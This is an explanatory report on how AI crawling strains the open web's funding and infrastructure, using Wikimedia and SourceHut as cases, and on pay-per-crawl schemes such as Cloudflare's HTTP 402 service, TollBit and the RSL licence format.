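# Charging AI companies for web content by use, and the risk of putting the open web behind paywalls

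## How the open web was paid for, and what AI crawling changed

Charging AI companies for web content by use means billing them each time their software fetches a page, or each time material from the page appears in an answer. Until recently, AI companies mostly took pages for free, while a few large publishers sold them broad access for a fixed sum. Supporters of charging by use hope it will replace income that free websites are losing. Critics worry that restrictions meant to make AI companies pay will end up restricting people too, along with the researchers and archives that use software to collect pages. All of them have a stake in the open web, meaning pages that anyone can read without paying or logging in and that software can fetch.

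### Who pays for a free page

When a web page is free to read, someone other than the reader pays for it. Advertisers fund much of the news, as Rynne Whitnah points out in IBM's *The web's top user?*, and they pay more when more people see or click their advertisements. Wikipedia and many smaller sites rely on donations, which they ask for on their pages. Other publishers keep some pages free in the hope that regular readers will subscribe, and use the subscription fees to fund the free pages. Many people also write for no money. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, counted the pleasure of being read as a return alongside advertising and subscriptions in *Content Independence Day* (2025).

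Advertisements, donation appeals and subscription offers on a web page bring in money only if people open the page.

Writing a web page costs money once, but showing it to one more person costs almost nothing and doesn't stop anyone else from reading it. (Economists call such a good non-rival.) A price high enough to pay for the writing therefore keeps out some readers who could be served for almost nothing. Suppose a local paper spends $5,000 on an investigation and each copy costs a hundredth of a cent to send. At 50 cents a read, 10,000 buyers would cover the reporting, but a reader who would have paid 20 cents goes without, and turning her away saves the paper only a hundredth of a cent. If the paper instead charges only what a copy costs to send, everyone who is curious can read the investigation, but 10,000 readers bring in one dollar, which won't pay for another investigation.

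Advertising avoided the problem because a site could turn nobody away and still earn more as its readership grew. Donations work similarly, with a few people paying for everyone. Neither method works when the visitor is software. *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Prince telling a podcast interviewer, "Bots don't click on ads." Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, notes that an AI company might also fetch a page once and then cite it in thousands of answers, any of which may take the place of a visit. Fetching in very large volumes also costs the site money, as Wikipedia's operators have found.

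### The exchange with search engines

Free pages still need readers, and for most of the web's history search engines supplied them. A search engine uses a crawler, software that fetches web pages automatically, to copy pages. It builds an index from the copies and gives people who search a list of links. Prince summarized Google's offer to site owners as "let us copy your content for search, and we'll send you traffic." McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, call the arrangement a social contract in which the search engine gets free access and the source gets a credited link. There was no signed agreement, but the arrangement held because both sides gained and because a site that shut out the crawlers became very hard to find.

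Since 1994, site owners have been able to put a file named robots.txt at the root of a site with instructions for crawlers, such as which ones may enter and which parts they should leave alone (Calvano, 2025, *AI Bots and Robots.txt*). The file does not stop a crawler whose operator ignores it.

A content delivery network is a company, such as Cloudflare or Akamai, whose servers stand between a site and its visitors. Sites hire these networks mainly for speed and protection against attacks, but because every request passes through the network's servers, the network can also count crawlers, block them or ask them for money. More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. That makes Cloudflare the best single source of numbers on crawling. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so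 its commentary deserves more suspicion than its counts.

AI companies fetch pages for three purposes, and they stand in quite different relations to the old exchange:

- A **training crawler** collects text from which a model will learn. The model's later output normally carries no link back to any particular page.
- A **search crawler** builds an index, as Google's always has, so that a service can find pages and perhaps link to them.
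- An **agent fetch** happens in real time, when a person gives an AI assistant a task and the assistant opens a page to carry it out.

OpenAI runs separate bots for training (GPTBot), search (OAI-SearchBot) and fetches that a user triggers (ChatGPT-User). Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both the search index and Google's AI products. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) reports that training, which cannot bring a site visitors, made up 79% of crawling by AI bots in July 2025, while search made up 17% and fetches for users about 3%.

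### Fewer clicks from search

Changes to search also weakened the exchange. In May 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its results in the United States. This made Google partly an answer engine, a service that writes its own answers to questions using web pages, with or without links.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is the most careful public measurement of what people do after seeing an AI summary in their search results. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults throughout March 2025, during which they made 68,879 Google searches. In April Pew ran each search again to see which results pages had a summary, and 12,593 of them (18%) did. On those pages, users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and a source inside the summary in 1%, for a total of about 9%. On pages without a summary,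 they clicked a result in 15% of visits. Users were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary (26%) than after one without (16%).

The summaries may not explain all of that gap, because Pew compared different searches, not the same search with and without a summary. Google showed summaries for 8% of searches of one or two words and for 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types the name of a bank wants the bank's website and will click, while someone who types a whole question may want a single fact, and might have found it in the preview text under a link even before summaries existed. Under the old exchange, too, many searches brought websites no visit. About two-thirds of all the searches, with or without a summary, ended with the user searching Google again or leaving without clicking a result.

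Figures from the publishers' side point the same way. Chartbeat sells analytics software to thousands of publishers and can see where their page views come from. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* gives its count of page views arriving from traditional search engines, which over two years fell by:

- 60% for small publishers (1,000 to 10,000 page views a day),
- 47% for medium-sized ones (10,000 to 100,000),
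- 22% for large ones (more than 100,000).

These losses are in visits from search, not total readership. Average weekly page views across all of Chartbeat's publishers dropped only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios calls normal for a year with fewer elections. Direct visits, email and apps made up part of the difference. Small publishers may have had a much worse year than the average, since they lost the most search traffic and have the weakest brands to attract readers without it. Visit counts also don't show why search traffic fell. Google's summaries are an obvious possible cause, but the company also changes its rankings, and some people have moved their questions to chatbots.

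Page views from ChatGPT links more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, but chatbots still supplied under 1% of publishers' referred page views. Page views from Google Search fell 34% over the same twelve months.

### How many of the visitors are software

AI bots visited websites more often as fewer readers arrived from search. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, compares AI and human visits across the sites in its network. TollBit (2025) reported that about one visitor in 200 was an AI bot at the start of 2025. By the second quarter there was one AI visit for every 50 human visits, and by the fourth quarter one for every 31, according to Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping*. A later Digiday article gives about one in 33 for the first half of 2026, but that figure covers only European sites, so it doesn't show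 whether the rise has stopped.

TollBit can count only the bots it recognises. Its *State of the Bots* (2025) warns that newer AI browsers and scraping tools appear in a site's logs as ordinary Chrome, load the advertisements and solve the puzzles meant to catch bots. Some of the visits counted as human are therefore probably not human. Human visits also fell 5% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, which would have slightly lowered the ratio of human to bot visits even if bot traffic had not changed.

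TollBit's figure of one visit in 31 is about 3%. Yet on 3 June 2026 Prince announced that bots now made 57.4% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network. Both figures can be right, because TollBit counts AI bots on publishers' sites, while Cloudflare counts all automated visitors on all kinds of sites.

It also covers only part of the traffic. The chart behind it, on Cloudflare Radar's *Traffic Worldwide* page, counts only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. When a person opens a page, the browser fetches the HTML and then perhaps forty more files for images, fonts and scripts. A crawler collecting only text can stop after the HTML. If one person and one crawler read the same page, each would account for half of the HTML requests, but the person would account for 41 of the 42 requests in total. Bots made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of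 2026, up from 30.1% a year before, according to the Cloudflare Radar data in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). The HTML share is the better measure of who reads web pages, but Cloudflare's own later posts wrongly shorten it to a share of "traffic".

The headlines also made too much of software passing half of web traffic. Search Engine Journal, drawing on Cloudflare's review of 2025, reports that people generated 47% of HTML requests on 2 December that year. By that count, software was in the majority six months before Prince's announcement. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that Thales, a French security and defence company, dates the crossover to 2023 using its own data. There is no standard method for settling whether Cloudflare or Thales is right.

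Most of these bots, moreover, are not AI crawlers. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), a search-marketing firm's compilation of Cloudflare Radar data, has the split for that month:

| Who made the request | Share, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bots not classed as AI | 54.6% |
| People | 35.0% |
| AI bots | 6.3% |
| Mixed-purpose crawlers such as Googlebot | 4.0% |

SEOmator labels these figures as shares of traffic, but they appear to be shares of HTML page requests, because the categories match a Radar chart of those requests and the human share is consistent with it. The large top row includes a lot of older kinds of automation, and may also include scrapers that gather text for AI companies without identifying themselves.

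Training crawlers make up a large share of AI crawling but a small share of the requests a typical web server handles. If AI bots and mixed-purpose crawlers together make about a tenth of page requests, training crawlers alone can't have accounted for 50.6% of all traffic in June 2026, as Rijo writes, repeating a claim that has circulated in the trade press. Weiss and colleagues give a nearly identical figure for that month, but as a share of *crawler* requests, 52% of which were for training, up from 22% in spring 2025. By October, training accounted for 43.8% of requests from AI bots and mixed-purpose crawlers combined, or roughly 4% to 5% of all page requests.

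### Pages taken for each visitor sent

For a site owner deciding whether the old exchange is still worthwhile, total traffic matters less than how many visits a platform sends back relative to the pages it crawls. The crawl-to-referral ratio is meant to measure this. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* page defines it as a platform's crawl requests for HTML pages divided by the HTML page visits that the platform refers. At 100 to 1, a company's crawlers fetch a hundred pages for each visit its services send back.

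The table combines Cloudflare's published figures for 2025 with SEOmator's monthly readings from Cloudflare Radar for 2026. Each number is pages crawled per visitor.

| Company | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,066 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
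| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

These ratios mean little without a month attached, because they can change greatly within months. Anthropic's fell by a factor of nearly 600 in 21 months. Much of the early fall followed the addition of web search to its assistant, Claude, in March 2025, which gave users links to click. Perplexity's answers have always linked to sources, but its ratio rose because its crawling grew much faster than its referrals. The ratio for the French company Mistral was 22 to 1 in January 2026 and 29,943 to 1 in July, and from August to October Cloudflare counted no visitors from it.

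Some of the movement comes from how referrals are measured. Cloudflare recognises a referral by a line in the visitor's request that names the previous site, and in October 2026 ChatGPT's links largely stopped sending that line. OpenAI's weekly ratio rose from 361 to 1,995. SEOmator could still count visits from ChatGPT to its own website because ChatGPT's links also carry a separate tag, and those visits had risen 48% since September. One site is weak evidence about the whole web, but the timing fits, and OpenAI's October figure in the table is surely too high.

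The ratio also combines crawling for different purposes, so a company that trains a large model will score badly even if its search product often links to other sites. And when there are very few referrals, a small change in their number changes the ratio greatly.

Google's ratio hardly changes in the table, although Chartbeat measured a 34% fall in page views from Google Search during 2025. The mix of sites probably explains part of the difference, since Cloudflare serves shops, software firms and many other kinds of site as well as publishers. The January readings also miss the spring decline. In April 2025, Google's ratio reached 22.5, and its referrals to the news sites in Cloudflare's sample were 15% lower than in January.

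Even after these losses, Google supplied 91% of the referrals that Cloudflare counted in October 2026. ChatGPT's share peaked at 0.9% in July. A site owner who blocks GPTBot therefore loses almost no readers, but one who blocks Googlebot would lose most of the visitors who arrive from elsewhere on the web. Weiss and colleagues complain that Google also uses Googlebot to collect content for its AI.

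## What crawling costs a site, and charges meant to recover it

Crawlers send few visitors back to a site and add to its bills. Sending a page to a crawler can cost more than sending the same page to a person.

### Why a crawler can cost more than a reader

Busy sites keep copies of popular pages in caches on servers close to their readers. If the nearest cache has the page a reader wants, it sends the page immediately. If not, the request goes to the site's main data centre, which finds or builds the page and sends it back, and the cache keeps a copy for the next reader. The longer route uses more computing and long-distance traffic.

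Caching works well for human readers because they tend to read the same pages. A crawler collecting a whole site fetches every page, including those nobody has opened for months. If a site had a million pages and its cache held the 10,000 most popular, which made up 90% of what people read, a thousand human visits would send 100 requests to the main data centre. A thousand crawler fetches spread evenly over the site would send 990, putting about ten times as much load on the data centre.

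Crawlers also fetch in bulk. Ten million fetches spread evenly over a month come to about four a second, which a small site may be able to handle. If the crawler makes them all in one day, the site has to answer 116 a second, and it needs enough machines for that day even if they sit idle for the rest of the month.

Crawlers revisit pages because an index goes out of date and the crawler's operator usually doesn't know which pages have changed. Conroy says, based on Cloudflare's data, that more than 50% of crawling by "good bots" re-fetches unchanged pages. These repeat fetches cost the site money to send the pages and the AI company money to process them.

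### Wikimedia's figures

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, published the best-known account of these costs in April 2025. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. Most of the growth came from programs copying images from Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million freely licensed files, for AI models.

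They also found that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, meaning requests that reach the core data centres. Engineers discovered this during a migration of the Foundation's systems, when they noticed that only a fraction of this traffic came from clients that ran JavaScript, as web browsers normally do. The two percentages imply that a bot's page view caused about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's, but this is a rough figure because some of the expensive requests were not page views. Crawlers were also going through the Foundation's bug tracker and code review site.

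People often repeat these numbers without their qualifiers. The 50% applies to media downloads, although Petrillo and Müller's talk for internet engineers, *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, shortened it to "bandwidth usage". The 65% is a share of the most expensive traffic, not of all traffic or of spending. Neither number measures what the crawlers cost in dollars.

Scraping affected readers when it coincided with a surge in human traffic. After Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article drew 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers handled. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues say that the Foundation is equipped for such spikes, but that steady scraping had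 used up much of the spare capacity.

Data queries can be expensive too, even when the replies are small. The Wikimedia Foundation reports that it investigated OpenAI's agents, which crawled millions of its pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries (Greig, 2026). The Foundation thinks the agents may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May 2026.

Smaller sites are less able to absorb the effects of crawling. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) highlights SourceHut, a small company that hosts open-source code. Its founder, Drew DeVault, wrote in March 2025 that fighting off AI crawlers was taking 20% to 100% of his working time in any given week, and that the site was having dozens of short outages a week. The crawlers ignored robots.txt and requested pages that are slow to produce, such as the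 line-by-line history of a file, which the server has to compute afresh. The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, many used for only one request, so blocking an address achieved little. The main burden on SourceHut was DeVault's time, which bandwidth bills don't include. Museums, libraries and research repositories report similar strain.

### Fewer readers, and perhaps fewer donors and editors

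While bots were increasing Wikipedia's costs, its human readership was shrinking. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* cites the Foundation's count that people viewed 8% fewer pages between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. An apparent surge of readers in Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots imitating people. If more bots passed as people in 2025 than in 2024, the real fall was larger than 8%. According to Pew Research Center, the bots that Wikipedia recognised produced more than 88 billion views in 2025.

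AI summaries in search results probably account for only part of the fall. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI Overviews reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, though Google disputes the measure. According to a Wikimedia engineer, 60% of page views arriving from other sites come from Google. If both figures are right, the summaries removed about 3% of those page views. The Foundation also blames chatbots and people looking for information on social media.

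Wikipedia's donors and volunteer editors usually start out as readers. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer donors and editors. The Foundation's accounts show little sign of this so far. *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025) reports that the Foundation had record revenue in the year to June 2025. The following year, revenue was slightly lower, at $207.5 million, and spending was $208.5 million.

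Total revenue is an imprecise test, because it includes more than donations and larger gifts from loyal donors could hide a shortage of new ones. It also doesn't measure any loss of editors. Still, the Foundation is not close to financial collapse. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) reports that an appeal citing rising hardware costs annoyed people who knew about the Foundation's $328 million in assets. SourceHut and most other open-source projects have no comparable reserves.

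### Recovering a cost and charging a royalty

Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales wants AI companies to "pay their fair share" because their millions of requests cost "real money", according to Digital Journal's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026). That is an argument for recovering costs. A newspaper that wants AI companies to help pay for its reporting is asking for a royalty, a payment for the content itself. The two charges can differ in size by a factor of a hundred, though people often discuss them as if they were one.

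Suppose an AI company fetches 10 million files from a site in a month, each 2 megabytes, about the size of a photograph. At $0.05 per gigabyte, sending those 20,000 gigabytes costs the site $1,000. If the site charges one cent per fetch, it receives $100,000. Both prices are illustrative, and real ones vary widely.

| Fetches in a month | Bandwidth charge at $0.05 per GB | Royalty at 1 cent per fetch |
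|---|---|---|
| 10 million files of 2 MB | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 million text pages of 0.1 MB | $50 | $100,000 |
| 5 million files of 2 MB | $500 | $50,000 |

At these prices, sending a photograph costs a hundredth of a cent, and sending a page of text costs a twentieth of that. A bandwidth charge would therefore earn almost nothing for a site that publishes mostly text, however much its articles cost to write. The charge would cover the cost of delivery but wouldn't replace lost advertising revenue.

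The bandwidth charge in the table also leaves out some costs. It is the same whether the crawler spreads its fetches over a month or makes them in a day, and it excludes the processor time needed to generate pages that the server has to compute. If the site spends $10,000 worth of an engineer's time dealing with the crawler, the full cost to recover in the first row is $11,000, still far below the royalty. At a small site like SourceHut, though, staff time might cost more than a royalty would bring in.

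A charge to recover crawling costs needs a different justification from a royalty. A site can ask for its costs back even if it has no claim over the content, just as a library can charge for photocopying a book whose copyright has expired. A royalty depends on a legal right to refuse the use or a practical ability to withhold the page. It is also easier to agree on a reasonable amount for costs, because the site can show its bills, whereas there is no obvious way to work out what one article contributes to a model.

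### Wikimedia Enterprise

Wikimedia charges companies for delivering its text, while the text itself stays free. Its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, which the Wikimedia Foundation announced in 2021, offers a faster and more dependable way to get material that companies could also copy from the website. Buyers connect through an API, which lets one program request data from another. They get high volumes, contractual guarantees of service, and articles already separated into parts such as tables, references and citations, which scrapers often garble. A free tier covers lighter use.

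For Wikipedia's 25th anniversary in 2026, Wikimedia announced partners including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. The companies did not disclose what they pay. Wikimedia Enterprise also lists smaller partners, including the search engine Ecosia and the AI firms Pleias, ProRata.ai and Nomic AI.

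In its financial report for the year to June 2025, Wikimedia Enterprise counted 13 commercial customers on its paid tier. Some were on trial and some gave support in kind, so fewer than 13 may have been paying cash. Revenue rose to $8.3 million from $3.4 million the year before. After costs of $4.4 million, the service made a profit of $3.9 million, its first for a full year. It has since repaid what the Foundation invested in starting it.

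The Wikimedia Foundation receives far more from donations than from Enterprise. In the year to June 2024, Enterprise brought in $3.4 million, while the Foundation's audited accounts show $168.2 million in contributions. Enterprise's revenue more than doubled the following year but was still only 4% of the Foundation's total. The Foundation caps Enterprise's share at 30% so that most of its money keeps coming from small donors and no group of companies can gain undue influence over it.

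Enterprise's stated purpose is to make large companies pay for their own heavy use, so that donors don't subsidise them. But its prices are well above the cost of moving data. Internet hosting cost Enterprise $478,000, less than 6% of what its customers paid. Staff, software and support account for a good deal of the rest, but nearly half of the revenue was profit. That profit isn't a royalty, because customers already have permission to use the text.

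Wikipedia's volunteers publish their articles under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the text, provided that they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. The volunteers keep the copyright, so the Wikimedia Foundation can't sell exclusive rights, and the licence rules out charging a royalty for uses that follow its terms. But as Petrillo and Müller write, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not", and the licence doesn't oblige the Foundation to send anyone a hundred million files at top speed.

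Free copying also limits what Enterprise can charge. A customer may legally republish all the text it receives, and a company that finds the price too high can get a free copy elsewhere. But it can't easily find another source that reliably delivers the latest version of every article in a tidy format. A newspaper that let everyone republish its articles couldn't cover its reporting costs this way.

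The Foundation does press AI companies to give credit, as the licence requires. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a brief the Foundation submitted to a US court in the autumn of 2026. In it, the Foundation accepts that training a model on copied pages is fair use, meaning it needs no permission under US copyright law. But it argues that a chatbot fetching pages to answer a question is different, and must follow the licence. Credit matters to Wikipedia financially as well as in principle, because a link can bring back a reader who later donates or edits.

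### Cutting the cost instead

A site that mainly wants lower bills can also try to make crawling cheaper, without charging anyone.

One way is to offer everything as a bulk download. Wikimedia has long published "dumps", large files that contain the full text of its projects, and one download can replace millions of page requests. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that this leaves companies with no excuse for crawling Wikipedia. He has a good case for the text, but the 50% growth came from media. An editor called HaeB pointed out beneath a reprint of the article by Mueller and colleagues that there had been no public dump of the Commons files for over a decade. Enterprise didn't appear to sell one either, so anyone who wanted the whole picture library had to crawl for it.

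Mueller replied that dumps might serve researchers and volunteer developers but wouldn't stop the companies, which scrape the whole web and prefer one tool that works on every site to a special arrangement with each. They were already crawling text that Wikimedia offered in bulk. Both points seem right. A media dump would remove a legitimate reason to crawl but do little about companies that don't look for dumps. Petrillo and Müller add that large companies don't always know what their own crawlers are doing, and that several teams may collect the same data separately.

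Rate limits, which cap how fast a visitor may download, deal with the peaks. Wikimedia's bot policy in April 2025 was that bots should use at most two connections at once for media files and stay below 25 megabits per second, or about 270 GB a day. At that rate, copying all 144 million Commons files would take nearly three years, assuming an average size of 2 MB. HaeB worried about the effect of such limits on the "right to fork", the freedom to copy an entire Wikimedia project and run it elsewhere, which protects volunteers if they lose faith in the Foundation. A crawler that spreads its requests over thousands of addresses, as happened at SourceHut, can stay under a limit that applies to each address.

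Some sites make each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before sending the page. Anubis, a free tool that many open-source projects adopted in 2025, sends the browser a string of characters. The browser then looks for a number to put at the end of the string so that a standard scrambling function (a hash) gives a result starting with, say, four zeros. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, and each of the 16 possible digits is equally likely in each position, so the browser needs 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 65,536 guesses on average. The browser keeps a pass for later pages, so a person waits only once, briefly, but a crawler that throws away its passes has to solve a new puzzle for every page.

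The puzzles are a weaker deterrent than they look. At five million guesses a second, a single processor core could solve ten million of them in about 36 hours, for a few dollars. The puzzles mostly stop crawlers that can't run JavaScript, but the newer scraping tools that TollBit describes can run it. They also shut out people who browse with JavaScript turned off.

Change signals tell a crawler's operator which pages have changed, so the crawler can skip fetches that are useless to both sides. Crawlers have long been able to request a page only if it has changed since a given date. If it hasn't, the server can reply with a short "not modified" code instead of the page. This saves bandwidth, but the server still has to handle a request that a change signal could have prevented.

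Cloudflare is well placed to provide such signals because so many sites send their pages through its network. In July 2026 it began a pilot with OpenAI, which The Next Web's *Cloudflare spent a year blocking AI crawlers* describes as a way to find fresh pages rather than to license them. In October, Cloudflare (2026) listed "fewer wasted requests" among the aims. It also said that its signals had helped OpenAI index hundreds of millions of new pages (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Search Can Draw On More Pages After A Cloudflare Pilot*). This helps sites that want ChatGPT's users to find them, but OpenAI has to fetch a new page to index it, so some sites may be crawled more than before.

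*Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's Matthew Prince said in November that OpenAI pays for these hints. An AI company will evidently pay for information that saves it work and keeps its answers current. Such payments are closer to Enterprise's business than to a royalty, and they don't show that the company would pay for the pages themselves.

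A royalty on each fetch gives a site a reason not to use change signals. If the signals removed half of the 10 million fetches in the example, a site that charged only for bandwidth would bill $500 less and spend $500 less. A site that charged a cent per fetch would save the same $500 but lose $50,000 of income, so it would earn more if the crawler kept fetching pages that hadn't changed.

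## How a site charges a crawler for a request

If a site charges a crawler a cent to fetch a page, its software and the crawler's have to agree on the price in the moment it takes to load the page. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and crawlers use to request pages, has had a code for payment since the 1990s. The server responds to each request with a three-digit code, some labelled lines called headers, and usually the page itself. Code 200 means that the request succeeded, 404 means that the server found no such page, and 402 means "Payment Required". The protocol's designers reserved 402 for future use but never specified how the payment would work, and hardly anyone used the code for almost thirty years.

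Cloudflare began using it in July 2025 in a service called Pay Per Crawl. The service is still in closed beta, so sites and AI companies have to apply to join. But Cloudflare's instructions for both are public, and they describe the payment process from start to finish.

### Proving who is asking

A site can't bill for a crawler's requests without knowing who runs the crawler. Most crawlers send a name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, in the user-agent header, but any program can send any name. If the site billed by user agent, someone else's scraper could send the name GPTBot, and OpenAI would be charged for its requests.

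Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes verifying a crawler's identity with Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signing requests. The crawler's operator generates two linked keys, which are long strings of characters, and keeps one secret and publishes the other. The crawler uses the secret key to compute a signature from chosen parts of each request, and Cloudflare checks it with the public key. Only someone who holds the secret key can produce a signature that passes. Cloudflare's sample signature covers the site's name and expires after an hour, so a stolen copy wouldn't work on another site or after it expires.

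The operator also has to register with Cloudflare, apply for a place on its list of verified bots, and connect an account at Stripe, a payment company. These steps give Cloudflare a way to bill operators and some control over which of them can buy access.

### One paid request

Suppose a verified crawler wants a newspaper's article about the city budget, and the paper charges one cent per fetch. Without the routine lines, the exchange looks like this:

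```
GET /news/city-budget.html
signature-agent: (where to find the crawler's public key)
signature-input: (what the signature covers, and when it expires)
signature: (the signature)

HTTP 402 Payment Required
crawler-price: USD 0.01

GET /news/city-budget.html
crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01
(the three signature lines again, now covering the price too)

HTTP 200 OK
crawler-charged: USD 0.01
(the article)
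```

The crawler requests the article and receives a price. To accept, it sends the request again with the price included, and it receives the article with a receipt. Cloudflare's servers handle this exchange, so the newspaper doesn't need to write any payment software.

If the paper raised its price to two cents between the two requests, the crawler's offer would no longer match. The crawler would get another 402 with the new price and would owe nothing. In December 2025, Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) announced that the signature must cover the price the crawler offers, so nobody can now reuse a signed one-cent offer after changing the amount to a dollar.

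A crawler can also skip the first round by stating the most it will pay in a header called `crawler-max-price`. If it offers up to two cents and the article costs one, it gets the article and pays one cent. If the article costs five cents, it gets a 402 response with the price. For a crawler collecting ten million pages, this could avoid ten million requests made only to learn the price.

Cloudflare also gives verified crawlers a list of the sites that have chosen to charge them, so crawlers can find sellers in advance. The list contains only domain names, so a crawler still has to send each site a request to compare prices.

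### Allow, charge or block

In the beta, a site owner chooses one of three settings for each crawler. "Allow" lets it in for free, "charge" lets it in only if it pays the price, and "block" keeps it out even if it would pay. A newspaper might allow a search crawler that sends it readers, charge a training crawler, and block one that has caused outages. Cloudflare warns its customers that a search engine may stop listing a site that charges the engine's crawler.

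Owners can choose "charge" even for a crawler whose operator has no account with Cloudflare. The crawler can't pay, so for now the setting works as a block, but the operator can learn from the 402 reply that access is for sale. Cloudflare applies a site's existing security rules first, so a crawler blocked by those rules never receives a price.

A 402 reply doesn't always mean that the crawler can buy the page on the spot. According to Cloudflare's documentation, *AI Crawl Control*, any site on a paid Cloudflare plan can send the code when it blocks a crawler, along with a custom message, such as an email address for licensing inquiries. A count of 402 replies would therefore include both price quotes and invitations to negotiate a license.

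By default, a site has one price for every page and every crawler it charges. The minimum price is a tenth of a cent. A few files, including robots.txt and the site map, are always free, and an owner can also exempt pages that help crawlers find the rest, such as the homepage.

Owners who want more than one price can turn on dynamic pricing, which lets the site's own software set a price for each page. A publisher could charge a cent for news and $3 for a research report. Cloudflare says in its FAQ that a site can't charge different crawlers different prices, but its instructions for dynamic pricing let a program set the price using details of the request, which might well include who sent it. Dynamic pricing also brings back some of the load that crawling puts on a site, because the site's server has to respond before Cloudflare can quote a price. If the page isn't cached, the site has to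 produce it even if the crawler then declines to pay.

### One bill for many sites

Cloudflare is the merchant of record for Pay Per Crawl, meaning it is formally the seller on the AI company's bill. It records a charge each time a crawler successfully gets a page, bills the crawler's operator for the total through Stripe, and pays the sites monthly. An AI company that buys from 10,000 sites therefore deals with one seller, and a small site can sell to a large AI company without negotiating a contract.

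Site owners have to trust Cloudflare's calculation of what they are owed. According to Cloudflare's documentation, they can't see their accrued balance in their control panel and should ask its staff for it. Payouts also have a minimum, so a site that earns a few cents may wait a long time to be paid. Crawler operators can keep better records because every successful response includes the amount charged.

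### TollBit's bot paywall

A publisher that uses TollBit sets up a second address on its own domain for TollBit to run, and has its content delivery network redirect AI bots there. People who visit the site still see the usual pages. Bots reach a paywall, and their operator has to open an account with TollBit and obtain a token, a string of characters that the crawler presents to get the page. The publisher sets the rates, and TollBit bills the AI company and passes the money on.

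This lets sites outside Cloudflare's network use TollBit. But something still has to recognise the bot and redirect it, so a scraper that passes for a person will stay on the free site.

### Stating terms in a file

The price headers in Pay Per Crawl give a price for fetching a page but don't specify what the buyer may do with it. A publisher might be happy for an answer engine to quote an article but want to charge much more, or refuse access, if the buyer plans to train a model on it.

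Really Simple Licensing (RSL) gives publishers a standard way to state such terms so that software can read them. RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025), published on 10 December 2025, has editors from Condé Nast, Ziff Davis, Yahoo, O'Reilly Media and the content delivery network Fastly, among others. The publisher writes a licence file and points to it, most simply with a line in robots.txt. The core of a licence can be this short:

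```xml
<content url="/news/">
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">ai-input</permits>
    <payment type="crawl">
      <amount currency="USD">0.01</amount>
    </payment>
  </license>
</content>
```

These terms let an AI system use any page under `/news/` as material for its answers, at one cent per crawl. Because the licence lists only that use, it excludes all others, including training and ordinary search. RSL treats search as a separate use, so a publisher that wants to stay in search results would have to add a free licence for it.

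A publisher can ask for payment in other ways by changing the word "crawl". RSL has terms for a one-time purchase, a subscription, and a payment each time someone trains a model on the content or the content contributes to an AI answer. A publisher can also ask only for a credit with a link, or for a good-faith contribution, an option developed with the non-profit Creative Commons. The licence can also treat commercial and educational users differently.

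A crawler can fetch the article without opening the RSL licence, just as it can ignore robots.txt. The specification requires software to read the licence first and obey it, but the requirement itself can't stop a company that ignores the standard. The parts of RSL that control access are optional. One lets a crawler obtain a token from a licence server, another lets it present the token to the site, and a third lets publishers encrypt files. A site that wants to turn away crawlers that haven't paid needs one of these or a separate system to block them.

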